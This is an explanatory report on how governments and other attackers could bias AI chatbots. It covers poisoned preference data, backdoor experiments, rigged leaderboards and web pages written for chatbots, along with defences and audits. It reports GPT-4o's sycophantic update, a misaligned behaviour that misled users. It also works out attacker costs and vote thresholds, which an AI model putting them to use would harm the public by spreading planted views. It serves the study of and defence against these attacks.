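Paid contractors gave most of the ratings in the datasets that developers have described publicly. OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to rank answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's 2022 predecessor. Meta collected more than a million comparisons from contractors for Llama 2 in 2023. Developers normally use these rankings to train a reward model, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that some methods skip that step. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the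 assistant itself to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

Vendors such as Scale AI recruit workers in many countries and sell their work to several developers. A hostile rater at one vendor could therefore affect more than one company's models.

Users also rate answers, and OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's responses to train its models. Other chatbots have similar buttons, but companies seldom publish how much weight the votes carry in training.

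Public leaderboards are another source of votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Developers advertise the ranking these votes produce, and they receive some of the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Its main conclusion was that the rankings favoured a handful of large companies, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

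### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ordinary users' votes seem to have helped make GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, behave in ways OpenAI did not want. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the votes probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It gave no separate measurement of the votes' effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

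OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem, even though nobody had attacked the system. Automated evaluations looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial relied partly on the same kind of votes as the training, so a model trained to win those votes was likely to do well in it. An attacker who could influence the votes used in training might be able to influence such a trial too.

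OpenAI recognised the flattery within days because it appeared in so many conversations. Slanted answers about a single border dispute would appear in very few conversations and could go unnoticed for much longer.

### How many hostile votes it takes

An attacker only has to outvote the people who rated answers on the same topic. Suppose a dataset contains 50 honest comparisons about a narrow dispute, and raters preferred answer A to answer B by 30 to 20. Eleven hostile votes for B would give it the majority, whether the whole dataset holds a thousand comparisons or ten million.

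More generally, suppose there are *n* honest votes and a share *p* of them favour the leading answer. The leading answer has *np* votes and the other has *n*(1 − *p*). A number *h* of hostile votes reverses the majority if *n*(1 − *p*) + *h* > *np*, which simplifies to

*h* > *n*(2*p* − 1)

An insider who can alter stored votes needs about half as many, because each alteration moves a vote from one side to the other.

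| Honest votes on the topic | Share for the leading answer | New hostile votes needed | Stored votes to alter instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 60% | 11 | 6 |
| 50 | 90% | 41 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 60% | 1,001 | 501 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 4,001 | 2,001 |

A bare majority has little effect on a reward model. If these were the only relevant comparisons, 31 votes to 30 would give B a lead of ln(31/30), or about 0.03 points, and training on that score would hardly favour B. The attacker would need 62 hostile votes instead of 11 to give B a one-point lead, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers it. Reward models also learn from ratings of related questions, so honest ratings of those questions might counteract the hostile votes, but the hostile votes might also affect answers to them.

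Close votes are common because honest raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings on questions of values do not express a settled opinion, because people make up a preference on the spot or interpret the same question differently. On such questions *p* may be close to a half, and a few hostile votes would be enough to change the result.

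### Experiments with poisoned preferences

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, summarise earlier experiments in which poisoning 1–5% of the preference data was enough to steer a model. In one of the best known, from 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who added a trigger to harmful requests and marked the harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data made the reward model unreliable when the trigger was present. The backdoor carried over to the finished assistant only when about 5% was poisoned, which would be 50,000 ratings in a dataset of a million comparisons.

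PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, covered 21 models. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and some attacks worked with triggers that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

These experiments assumed an attacker who could choose both the question and the answers to compare, but an ordinary user can only ask a question and vote on what the model writes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker with only that access could succeed. They prompted a 7-billion-parameter model so that it sometimes stated a false claim, then simulated a user who voted for the false version. They trained the model on 200 of these votes mixed with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback.

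One false claim described an animal that does not exist. Training raised the rate at which the model picked the false description in a multiple-choice question from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had phrased the requests. But when the researchers asked an open question about the animal, the model gave its original answer. The false description appeared in 16% of open answers only after they used 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. A user who cast those 5,000 poisoned votes would be easy to spot because they would all be about one imaginary animal.

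Votes had a much larger effect on programming. After only 200 hostile votes, the model included a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, a government might find it easier to change which of two familiar accounts of a war a model tends to give than to insert an invented event, though the researchers did not test this.

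They also found that the number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the data. In one multiple-choice test, the model originally chose a fake financial headline 34% of the time. Training on 100 hostile votes and 10,000 ordinary ones raised this to 73%. The ordinary votes came from a general dataset, so few or none of them would have concerned the headline. In the vote formula, *n* was close to zero, and the attacker had almost no honest votes to overcome. A topic that thousands of users had already rated would be a harder target.

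The attack was much more effective when the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves instead of relying on the model's output. 200 of these examples made the model repeat a false claim in 93% of open answers. A contractor whose job includes writing model answers could therefore do more damage than a user who can only vote.

The training method also matters. The main experiments used a technique that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With direct preference optimization (DPO), Hillel and colleagues report about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call these effects comparable to the main results, but the numbers are much lower.

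Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing one. They trained two models with DPO on preference data in which 10% of the pairs favoured a negative opinion of AI whenever AI was the topic.

| | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the model favoured the hostile choice, before | 6.5% | 1.3% |
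| The same, after | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New answers about AI that were negative, before | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the hostile preference almost perfectly but expressed it in only some of their new answers, possibly because DPO rewards a gap in likelihood between two answers. A model can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without becoming likely to write the preferred one. When the same researchers planted other backdoors through worked examples, which a model learns to imitate directly, success rates were 82% to 100%. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

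An insider could choose which votes to alter instead of altering them at random. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes this attack on a simplified form of DPO. Flipping one stored preference pushes training in a fixed direction, whatever the model's current weights, so the attacker must find the smallest set of flips whose pushes add up to the desired change. Finding that set is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives two algorithms that can find it under certain conditions. It also proves that the attack needs a minimum number of flips, which grows with how strongly the unaltered data pushes training away from the attacker's goal.

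Yang and colleagues cite earlier theory that the number of new preferences an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. This appears to conflict with the finding that 100 votes worked among 10,000, but both can be right. The theory concerns an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, while the experiment changed one answer that the other data had little bearing on.

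### Rigging a public leaderboard

Voters on Chatbot Arena are anonymous, and they do not learn which models they have compared until they have voted. But models have recognisable styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple program could usually identify a chosen model's answers from their wording, with over 95% accuracy on suitable questions. An attacker can use such a program to vote for a favoured model whenever it appears.

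The researchers tested this on a private copy of the leaderboard built from past votes. Of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models, six took fewer than 1,000 hostile votes, but one took 3,125. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), which used about 1.7 million past votes, found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank if the attacker also voted in contests between other models. Those votes help because the ranking depends on every model's results.

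Arena chooses the two models at random, so an attacker has to ask many questions before the right one appears. The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 questions, or 66 for each vote. If *N* is the number of questions, *m* the number each account may ask, *a* the price of an account, *b* the cost of each question and *d* the cost of building the recognition program, the attack costs

(*N* / *m*) × *a* + *N* × *b* + *d*

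Without any defences, the researchers put the total at about $440, nearly all of it for the program. If Arena limited each account to 100 questions and accounts cost ten cents each, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, adding only $206. Refusing to count repeated questions would be far more effective, because the attacker would have to prepare the program for each new question at an estimated $2.20. For 206,000 questions that comes to about $453,000, which a government could pay but few pranksters would. The invoice for the Israeli-funded Hanover Institute was roughly twice as large.

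Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. This caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but it missed those who followed the published ranking in those contests, because they looked like normal voters. The researchers could catch them by publishing a slightly altered ranking and watching for people who copied its errors, but larger alterations made the ranking less accurate. The researchers conceded that a well-funded attacker could hire real people and avoid detection.

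As of January 2025, Arena's developers knew of no attempts to rig the real leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged it to win bets on the ranking, but Arena disputed this. The motive is credible because such bets exist. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post about automated abuse, describes a betting market that pays out based on which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026.

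### Getting hired under a false identity

Companies that hire raters have more control than a public website does, but they also attract fraud. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model to do it. In 2025, Inc. magazine reported from internal records that unqualified contributors had submitted spam and chatbot-written text to a Scale AI project for Google. Scale disputed the story. Business Insider reported the same year that people were trading contractors' accounts in Facebook groups. When an account is traded, someone new does the rating, even if the company checked the identity of the person who opened it.

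These people wanted to be paid for little or no work. Their ratings add noise, which makes a model worse without favouring any government. But their cases show that people can get through the hiring process while lying about who they are or what work they do.

North Korea has used stolen identities to place workers in other remote jobs on a large scale. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States.

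The American security-training company KnowBe4 hired one such worker in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 noticed the deception when the worker's new laptop began loading malicious software. Malware detection would not catch a rater who did the assigned work and occasionally gave a dishonest preference.

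The North Korean workers mainly earn money for the government, although some have stolen data. Their success shows that a state can use false identities to place staff in companies that vet applicants. Rating jobs usually involve less scrutiny than engineering jobs, so they should be easier to get. None of the cases described here is a confirmed state attack on preference data. Such an attack would be hard to recognise, and a company that found one might not disclose it.

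### Checks on individual raters

A company that pays raters can decide what each of them sees, and this may be its most useful defence. If it assigns comparisons at random, hostile raters cannot concentrate on one topic. Suppose they make up a share *s* of the workforce and everyone does the same amount of work. Hostile votes on a topic then outnumber the honest majority's lead only if *s* > (1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1), or

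*s* > (2*p* − 1) / 2*p*

When honest raters split 60 to 40, the attacker needs more than one-sixth of the workforce. That could mean seven people on a team of 40, but more than 1,600 on a team of 10,000. Random assignment therefore means an attacker needs more raters as the workforce grows, and it costs the company almost nothing. It does not help with thumbs-up votes, because users choose their own questions. It is also weaker when a company needs specialists, since only a few people may be qualified to rate answers in Uyghur, for example.

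Identity checks make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. They work well against a spammer who signs up 50 times, but less well against stolen identities and rented accounts. For ordinary users, the check may be only a phone code, which costs an attacker a few cents.

Known-answer questions are comparisons whose right answer the company has already decided. Someone who clicks at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of answering ten in a row correctly. A careful hostile rater will answer most of these checks correctly and lie only on the target topic. If that topic makes up 1% of the questions, a set of 20 checks has an 18% chance of including it. Even then, the company needs an agreed answer, which may not exist for a political dispute.

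Reputation systems give more weight to raters with a good record, often measured by how much they agree with others. Suppose honest raters agree with their colleagues 73% of the time, and a hostile rater gives 500 honest ratings and five dishonest ones. The dishonest ratings lower that person's agreement rate by less than one percentage point, while chance typically moves a rate based on 500 ratings by about two. Three such raters could cast 15 hostile votes, enough to reverse the 30–20 majority, if the company gave them the topic often enough. Jia Tan similarly built a good record before planting the XZ backdoor.

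Weighting raters by agreement can also distort the data when there is no attacker. In two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's judgement about harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters may have been careless or may have understood the questions differently, so a developer who removes them is partly choosing whose opinions the model will learn.

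Limits per topic are simple and useful for user feedback. If only one vote per account counts on each topic, an attacker who needs 11 votes needs 11 accounts. At ten cents each, those accounts would cost about a dollar, so the limit has to come with a stronger identity check. A developer can also cap the total influence of user votes on any one topic, which limits the damage from any number of accounts but makes the model slower to learn from real complaints.

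Waiting before using votes gives investigators time to look for sudden bursts or linked accounts, though it will not expose someone who casts one dishonest vote a week. Castle describes a case in which the betting market Kalshi acted too soon. In June 2026, more than 500,000 artificial plays helped push a song to the top of Spotify's US chart. Kalshi paid out on that result before Spotify removed the plays and put the song in fourth place. Developers usually train on ratings weeks or months after collecting them, so a delay does them little harm.

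### Requiring agreement between opponents

X uses a different kind of check for Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate beneath misleading posts. A note needs support from people who usually disagree. The algorithm predicts each person's rating of each note as

rating = *μ* + *i*(user) + *i*(note) + *f*(user) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*(user) measures how generously the person rates, and *i*(note) measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their views. The two *f* values place the person and the note on a scale learned from past votes, which often resembles a left–right political scale. X generally shows a note when *i*(note) reaches about 0.4. If a thousand people on one side praise a note and the other side rejects it, the last term accounts for their votes and *i*(note) stays low.

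A developer could apply the same rule to preference data and train only on judgements shared by raters who usually disagree. A group of accounts that always voted together would then count for little, however large it became. An attacker would need raters with credible histories on both sides.

Patient attackers can build those histories by voting with each side for months before using their influence. They may also find it easier to block agreement than to create it. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025), a hostile minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. If attackers blocked an accurate answer in a training system, the model would be left with whatever it had learned from its pretraining corpus, which the same government might also have tried to influence.

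The rule excludes most notes even without an attack. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes submitted to X had never been published. Preference data on divisive subjects might suffer similar losses. The method also needs many people who have rated the same items and fall into recognisable camps. That may work for American politics, but a dispute over a mine in a small country may have too few raters for the algorithm to learn who usually disagrees with whom.

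### Screening the examples and removing the votes

Some companies also train on conversations that users contribute, and could try to screen out suspicious ones. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. The poisoned examples made a model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. They tried three programs that look for unusual text, applying each to the questions, the answers and both together, and also asked a language model to judge the examples.

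Five of these ten set-ups found none of the poisoned examples. The best, with an F1 score of 0.378, found 39% of them, but nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless. The language model found 4%. The researchers had given the detectors some help by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know.

The screening failed because the poisoned examples were fluent, relevant and harmless when read one at a time. The test used worked examples rather than votes, but a vote contains even less for a program to inspect. Comparing many contributions from the same person might work better, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test that.

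Developers can avoid outside votes when software can check an answer, for example by running a program or comparing the solution to a maths problem with the correct one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that training with these checks uses no preference labels from outsiders, so an attacker has none to corrupt. An attacker can still poison the tasks, however. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with 200 poisoned tasks, regardless of the size of the dataset. Automatic checking also works only for questions with verifiable answers, so a developer who wants a model to answer well when asked which side is to blame for a war still depends on somebody's judgement.

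## Audits of chatbots that search the web

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat claims from a planted page that never entered its training data. Auditors test for this by collecting false claims that governments have spread, asking chatbots about them and scoring the answers. Published failure rates range from 5% to 71%. Most of that variation seems to come from which claims the auditors picked and which answers they counted as failures.

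### Six audits

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites for reliability, produced the most widely quoted figure. In March 2025 it asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, putting each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time, often citing Pravda pages, according to Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025), an article by one of the company's editors.

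A second NewsGuard audit covered false claims in the news more generally. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that the ten chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. It attributes these changes to the spread of live web search. The share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, slightly more of the additional answers were wrong (17 points) than right (14 points).

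Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. On one day in April 2025 they put 13 questions about Russian claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, 14 of them from Gemini. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, but only four of those answers used the link to support the claim.

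In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. They chose 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran, and asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk if it began with a direct correction, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

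NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page uncritically repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine links repeating the falsehood and one fact-check would pass. The chatbots completely failed less often than the search engines did, even under this generous rule. The AI-written summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries still debunked most claims, while those on Microsoft's Bing mostly failed to.

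In another NewsGuard audit published the same month, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots refusing to answer.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reported the highest rates, in a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large published in October 2026. GDI chose data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%.

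| Audit | Claims | Systems | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | About a third |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network and other Russian claims | 4 chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 35% |
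| NPR, July 2026 | Russia, China and Iran | 6 chatbots | Anything short of a full debunk | About a quarter |
| Lin and Blachez, published August 2026 | Pro-China | 10 Western chatbots | Not debunking, including refusals | 24% |
| Lin and Blachez, published August 2026 | Pro-China | 7 Chinese chatbots | Not debunking, including refusals | 53% |
| GDI, published October 2026 | Russian claims in data voids | 2 models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

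### Why the rates differ

GDI's definition of failure is the broadest. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry said so. Claude added that it had found the claim only in Russian state media and could not confirm it. GDI counted this as repeating the claim, although it is close to the best answer possible from the available sources. Mistral, in one answer, stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.

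GDI also reports that Claude presented the claims it repeated as true 28% of the time, and Mistral did so 48% of the time. Multiplying these figures by the repetition rates shows that Claude presented a false claim as true in 20% of all answers and Mistral in 34%. If only these answers count as failures, GDI's results look similar to those of NPR and NewsGuard, even though GDI's topics were chosen to be difficult.

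Counting refusals as failures can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's 2025 comparison counted only false answers as failures, and by that measure the chatbots got much worse in a year. The audit of Chinese chatbots also counted refusals. By that measure, the failure rate in NewsGuard's comparison fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, a clear improvement. A refusal doesn't tell users whether a rumour is true, but it also doesn't help a government spread it.

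Topics matter at least as much. Sadeghi reports that every chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly described the massacre at Bucha, in Ukraine, as a Russian atrocity. Reporters from many countries had covered it. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim in NPR's test, whereas GDI picked topics where such work was missing. Language probably matters too. NPR and Alyukov's team asked their questions in English, and NewsGuard found in January 2025 that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

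All these percentages are also less precise than they look. In a test of 15 claims, one claim that every chatbot gets wrong adds almost seven points to the failure rate. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If it asked every question eight times, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which supplies debunked claims and the websites that spread them, and Sadeghi's article recommends it. The company's full reports are available only through a form that collects sales contacts. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish all the questions or scoring rules for its March 2025 audit, and that it counted some answers against the chatbots even though they had flagged the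 claim as disinformation. NPR's result is somewhat reassuring because its journalists scored the answers themselves and found a rate close to the one NewsGuard found for Western chatbots that summer. But NPR relied on NewsGuard for the claims and the fact-checks.

Google objected to NPR's method on other grounds, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. DuckDuckGo, a search engine with its own AI summaries, made a similar complaint. Google is probably right that such questions are rare. None of these audits measures how often people see a false answer, because that depends on how many people ask about such claims, which only the companies know. As a hypothetical example, if one question in 100,000 concerns a planted claim and a quarter of the answers fail, a service that handles a billion questions a day would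 give 2,500 bad answers daily.

### Grooming or data voids

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite Pravda. Sadeghi describes a deliberate attempt to corrupt them, which the American Sunlight Project calls LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues think the citations mostly result from data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover.

To test this, Alyukov's team compared three kinds of question, reasoning that if grooming worked, Pravda links should appear in answers to all of them. Three questions about claims that major outlets had widely debunked produced no Pravda links in 96 answers. Five questions from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 links in 160 answers. Five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 links in 160 answers.

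The pattern fits data voids, but it is weak evidence against grooming. A publisher who wants to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that few others write about, so a competent grooming campaign should produce the same pattern. Propagandists can also create a void by inventing a story. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor had died in Ukraine, but the instructor had never existed. Honest journalists had no reason to write about such a person, so early searches for the story would have found only the fabrication, and several chatbots repeated it. Both explanations can be true of the same page, since someone may publish it to influence chatbots and a chatbot may then use it because little else covers the subject.

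Auditors could get better evidence by testing the effects of training and web search separately. They could ask the same questions with web search switched off. If the model still repeats a claim, it probably learned the claim in training, and if the claim disappears, the chatbot was getting it from the web. They could also remove the suspect sites from the search results. GDI did this for Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the list and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 without the list and 13 with it). This suggests that those sites were not the only source of the claims, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

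Neither test can establish intent. That requires documents such as the leaked plans of Russia's Social Design Agency, and nobody has published an equivalent for Pravda. Intent makes little difference to a company trying to fix its chatbot today, since it would treat the bad page the same way regardless. It matters more for next year, because reporting can permanently fill an accidental gap in coverage, but a deliberate campaign will move on to another subject.

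### Answers drawn from state media

In a data void, a chatbot may find only one government's version of events. Li and colleagues simulated this with 720 questions about which country owns each of 251 disputed territories. They asked about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the state-media articles that best matched each question.

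In one set-up, the model received only articles from the country whose language the question used, so a question about Crimea in Russian drew on Russian outlets alone. In the other, it received articles from all the countries claiming the territory. The researchers scored the English answers by whether they agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and set-up, and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8, as expected when Wikipedia is also the scoring standard.

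They also measured how much the answers depended on the language of the question. Let *a* be the rate of agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *b* the rate in the other claimants' languages. The relative gap is

(*a* − *b*) / *b*

For Llama and one other model, the gap exceeded 100% when they read a single country's English-language state media, so *a* was more than twice *b*. Articles in the country's own language caused less division. Governments may write more partisan material for foreigners, or models may give more weight to English text. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

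Giving the models every claimant's articles made their answers more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed with Wikipedia the least. A chatbot that reads both sides' state media may therefore give Russian and Ukrainian speakers the same answer without being any more accurate. The models had to name one country, so they could not explain that the territory was disputed. Newer models that question their sources, as Claude did over Volnoye, might do better.

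### A false video in an election campaign

Breaking news creates data voids that last only hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably AI-generated, appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, until X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers.

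The next morning NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Both companies had announced safeguards for the election a month earlier, and neither replied to NewsGuard's questions.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or simply benefited from them. The video was made for people and reached them without help from AI. Brandt also argues that chatbots let Russia reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. That may become true, but nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, so there is no figure to compare with the 850,000 views. The more certain harm is that someone who doubted the video and tried to check it with a chatbot could have received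 a confirmation.

### Web pages written for chatbots, on contract

Some governments now pay openly for this kind of influence, using a technique marketers call generative engine optimisation. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* quotes a security executive who compares it with search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting websites to rank well on Google.

In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's re-election campaign. The agreement called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reported that the firm had set up at least 11 sites by March 2026. The sites looked like separate organisations covering subjects such as technology,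 law and the war with Iran, but each carried a notice that it worked for the State of Israel. Parscale confirmed the aim and said the work was lawful, disclosed and accurate.

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, puts the contract's total value at $46.5 million. In a filing with the US Justice Department, Clock Tower X (2026) listed $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in total, under the heading "Digital Advertising". Much of the money may be unrelated to chatbots, because the firm also had to show its paid media to people at least 50 million times a month.

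Evidence that the sites worked is mixed. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. Four months later, the news site Drop Site found that several chatbots did cite them, often without mentioning Israel's role, and that Copilot and Gemini in particular had trained on the sites' text, according to *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* in the Quincy Institute's Responsible Statecraft. The claim about training needs stronger proof than the claim about citations. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, points out that writing pages for AI search is different from retraining a model. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

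Another contractor, the New York media company Piro, created the Hanover Institute, the government-funded website that published more than 100 reports in August 2026. The reports' titles are questions that people might ask a chatbot. Piro advertises a service for shaping AI answers, though its founder told Politico that the work for Israel puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Some of the reports do contradict Israeli government positions.

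Judging by the paperwork, the institute appears to have cost much less than the $900,000 payment that news reports usually connect with it. The work order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) assigns that sum to a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", with $400,000 for video production, and does not mention AI. The Jerusalem Post found a second order, worth $100,000 and dated 20 July, for researching and publishing "fact-based content". The second order is the better match because the institute began publishing on 6 August, although the filings do not show which order paid for the institute.

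Politico got ChatGPT to cite the institute by asking neutral questions. When The Jerusalem Post asked whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world, Perplexity, an AI search engine, relied heavily on the institute's material. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok cited no sources at all. Material from a new website had appeared in some chatbots' answers within weeks, at a cost of perhaps $100,000. The institute discloses its funding on its site, but a chatbot's user sees the notice only if the chatbot mentions it or the user clicks through.

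### Defences that change the next answer

Web search is the easiest of the three channels to attack. A chatbot reads only a few pages for each answer, so a publisher does not have to outweigh billions of documents or wait for a new model. The publisher can also ask the chatbot a question and see at once whether its page appears.

This channel is also the easiest to repair, because the operator can drop a bad page without retraining the model. Citations often show which page to drop, but they are imperfect. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

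Exclusion lists are the easiest fix, but they remove websites more reliably than they remove claims. GDI's test on Claude showed this, as did a NewsGuard audit in May 2025, which found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian sites. Blocking Pravda's copies leaves the originals online. The public blocklists that Tonneau and colleagues tested also missed almost two-thirds of the pages that supported Russian narratives. A list is still worth having because it stops a chatbot from sending readers to a fake news site.

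Reliability ratings are more flexible than bans, since a search system can prefer reliable sites without excluding the rest. NPR found more state-aligned sources in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. This may mean that bad sources mislead the model, or that harder questions have fewer good sources. In the second case ratings would do little, because the system would have few reliable pages to choose from. Ratings can also come too late for new sites. The Hanover Institute had published more than 100 reports before most rating organisations could have assessed it. Distrusting every new site would solve that problem, but it would also penalise honest ones.

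A chatbot can also use a doubtful page and say where it came from. In NPR's test, ChatGPT said, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from an audited count. But in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, only one of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim identified the site as a source of disinformation, and a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". The warning also has to come early. Meta AI repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the story.

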